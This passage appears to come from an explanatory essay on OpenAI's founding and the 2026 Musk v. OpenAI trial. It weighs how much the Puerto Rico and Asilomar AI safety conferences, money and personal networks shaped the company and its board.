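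Other evidence suggests wider motives. Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to develop AI more safely than Google and Facebook would, according to documents described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Brockman has written that he, Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others met for dinner in Menlo Park that summer and discussed whether a new laboratory could still catch up. Musk said he also took his fears to President Obama that year.

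Altman put more weight on control. He testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not want any single person, however well-meaning, to control AGI. He applied this to Musk, who he said had at first wanted 90 per cent of a proposed for-profit company. When the other founders asked what would happen to his control of it if he died, Altman said, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

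Musk admitted that he had wanted a majority stake and four of the seven board seats. He said new shareholders would later have diluted his share, as they had at Tesla (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had never guaranteed this. They also said that he had supported a for-profit company in 2017, had left in 2018 after losing a power struggle, and was now trying to hurt a competitor. He had given OpenAI about $38 million and later founded xAI, a for-profit rival. Neither account is impartial, because both sides had billions of dollars at stake.

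On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026).

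### How much the conferences decided

The conferences play no role in the reported testimony about OpenAI's founding. Musk and Sutskever, who was then still a Google researcher, both attended the Puerto Rico conference and may well have talked there. Altman, Brockman and Page do not appear in the biographies or the photograph. The conference could have introduced at most two of the principal founders to each other, and the decisions that followed came from private conversations among a few people with money or rare skills.

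OpenAI's founding also shows that a friendly conference could do little about distrust. Four Google employees had helped to plan the Puerto Rico meeting, and participants left talking about a shared project. Within a year Musk, the meeting's most famous guest, had started OpenAI, which was meant to be Google's opposite. He and Page both attended the 2017 Asilomar meeting, where participants agreed that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

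Thirteen months later, Musk told OpenAI's staff that he was leaving to pursue AGI elsewhere. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified that Musk seemed to want to build it very fast because he feared that someone else would get there first and misuse it. Achiam told him in front of everyone that this was unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". Dario Amodei later gave Achiam a golden trophy of a jackass inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam's stake in OpenAI is worth more than $50 million, which is a reason for caution about his account. If his account is accurate, Musk, a sponsor of the Asilomar conference, was ready to join the kind of race its participants had warned against.

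The network mattered more in running OpenAI than in founding it. Many of the people in the trial had been at Asilomar. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, and Teller were guests there and later witnesses. Teller testified by video that he knew of no conditions on Musk's donations. Helen Toner of Open Philanthropy and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, were also guests. Both later sat on OpenAI's board and, with Sutskever, voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days and denied at the trial that he had tried to deceive the board.

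Money is a better explanation than attendance at the same conference for how Toner came to have that power. Attendance does not explain McCauley's power either. In the spring of 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, three times Musk's gift for safety research, and Karnofsky joined the board as part of the arrangement. Toner, his former colleague, became a director in 2021, the year he left the board.
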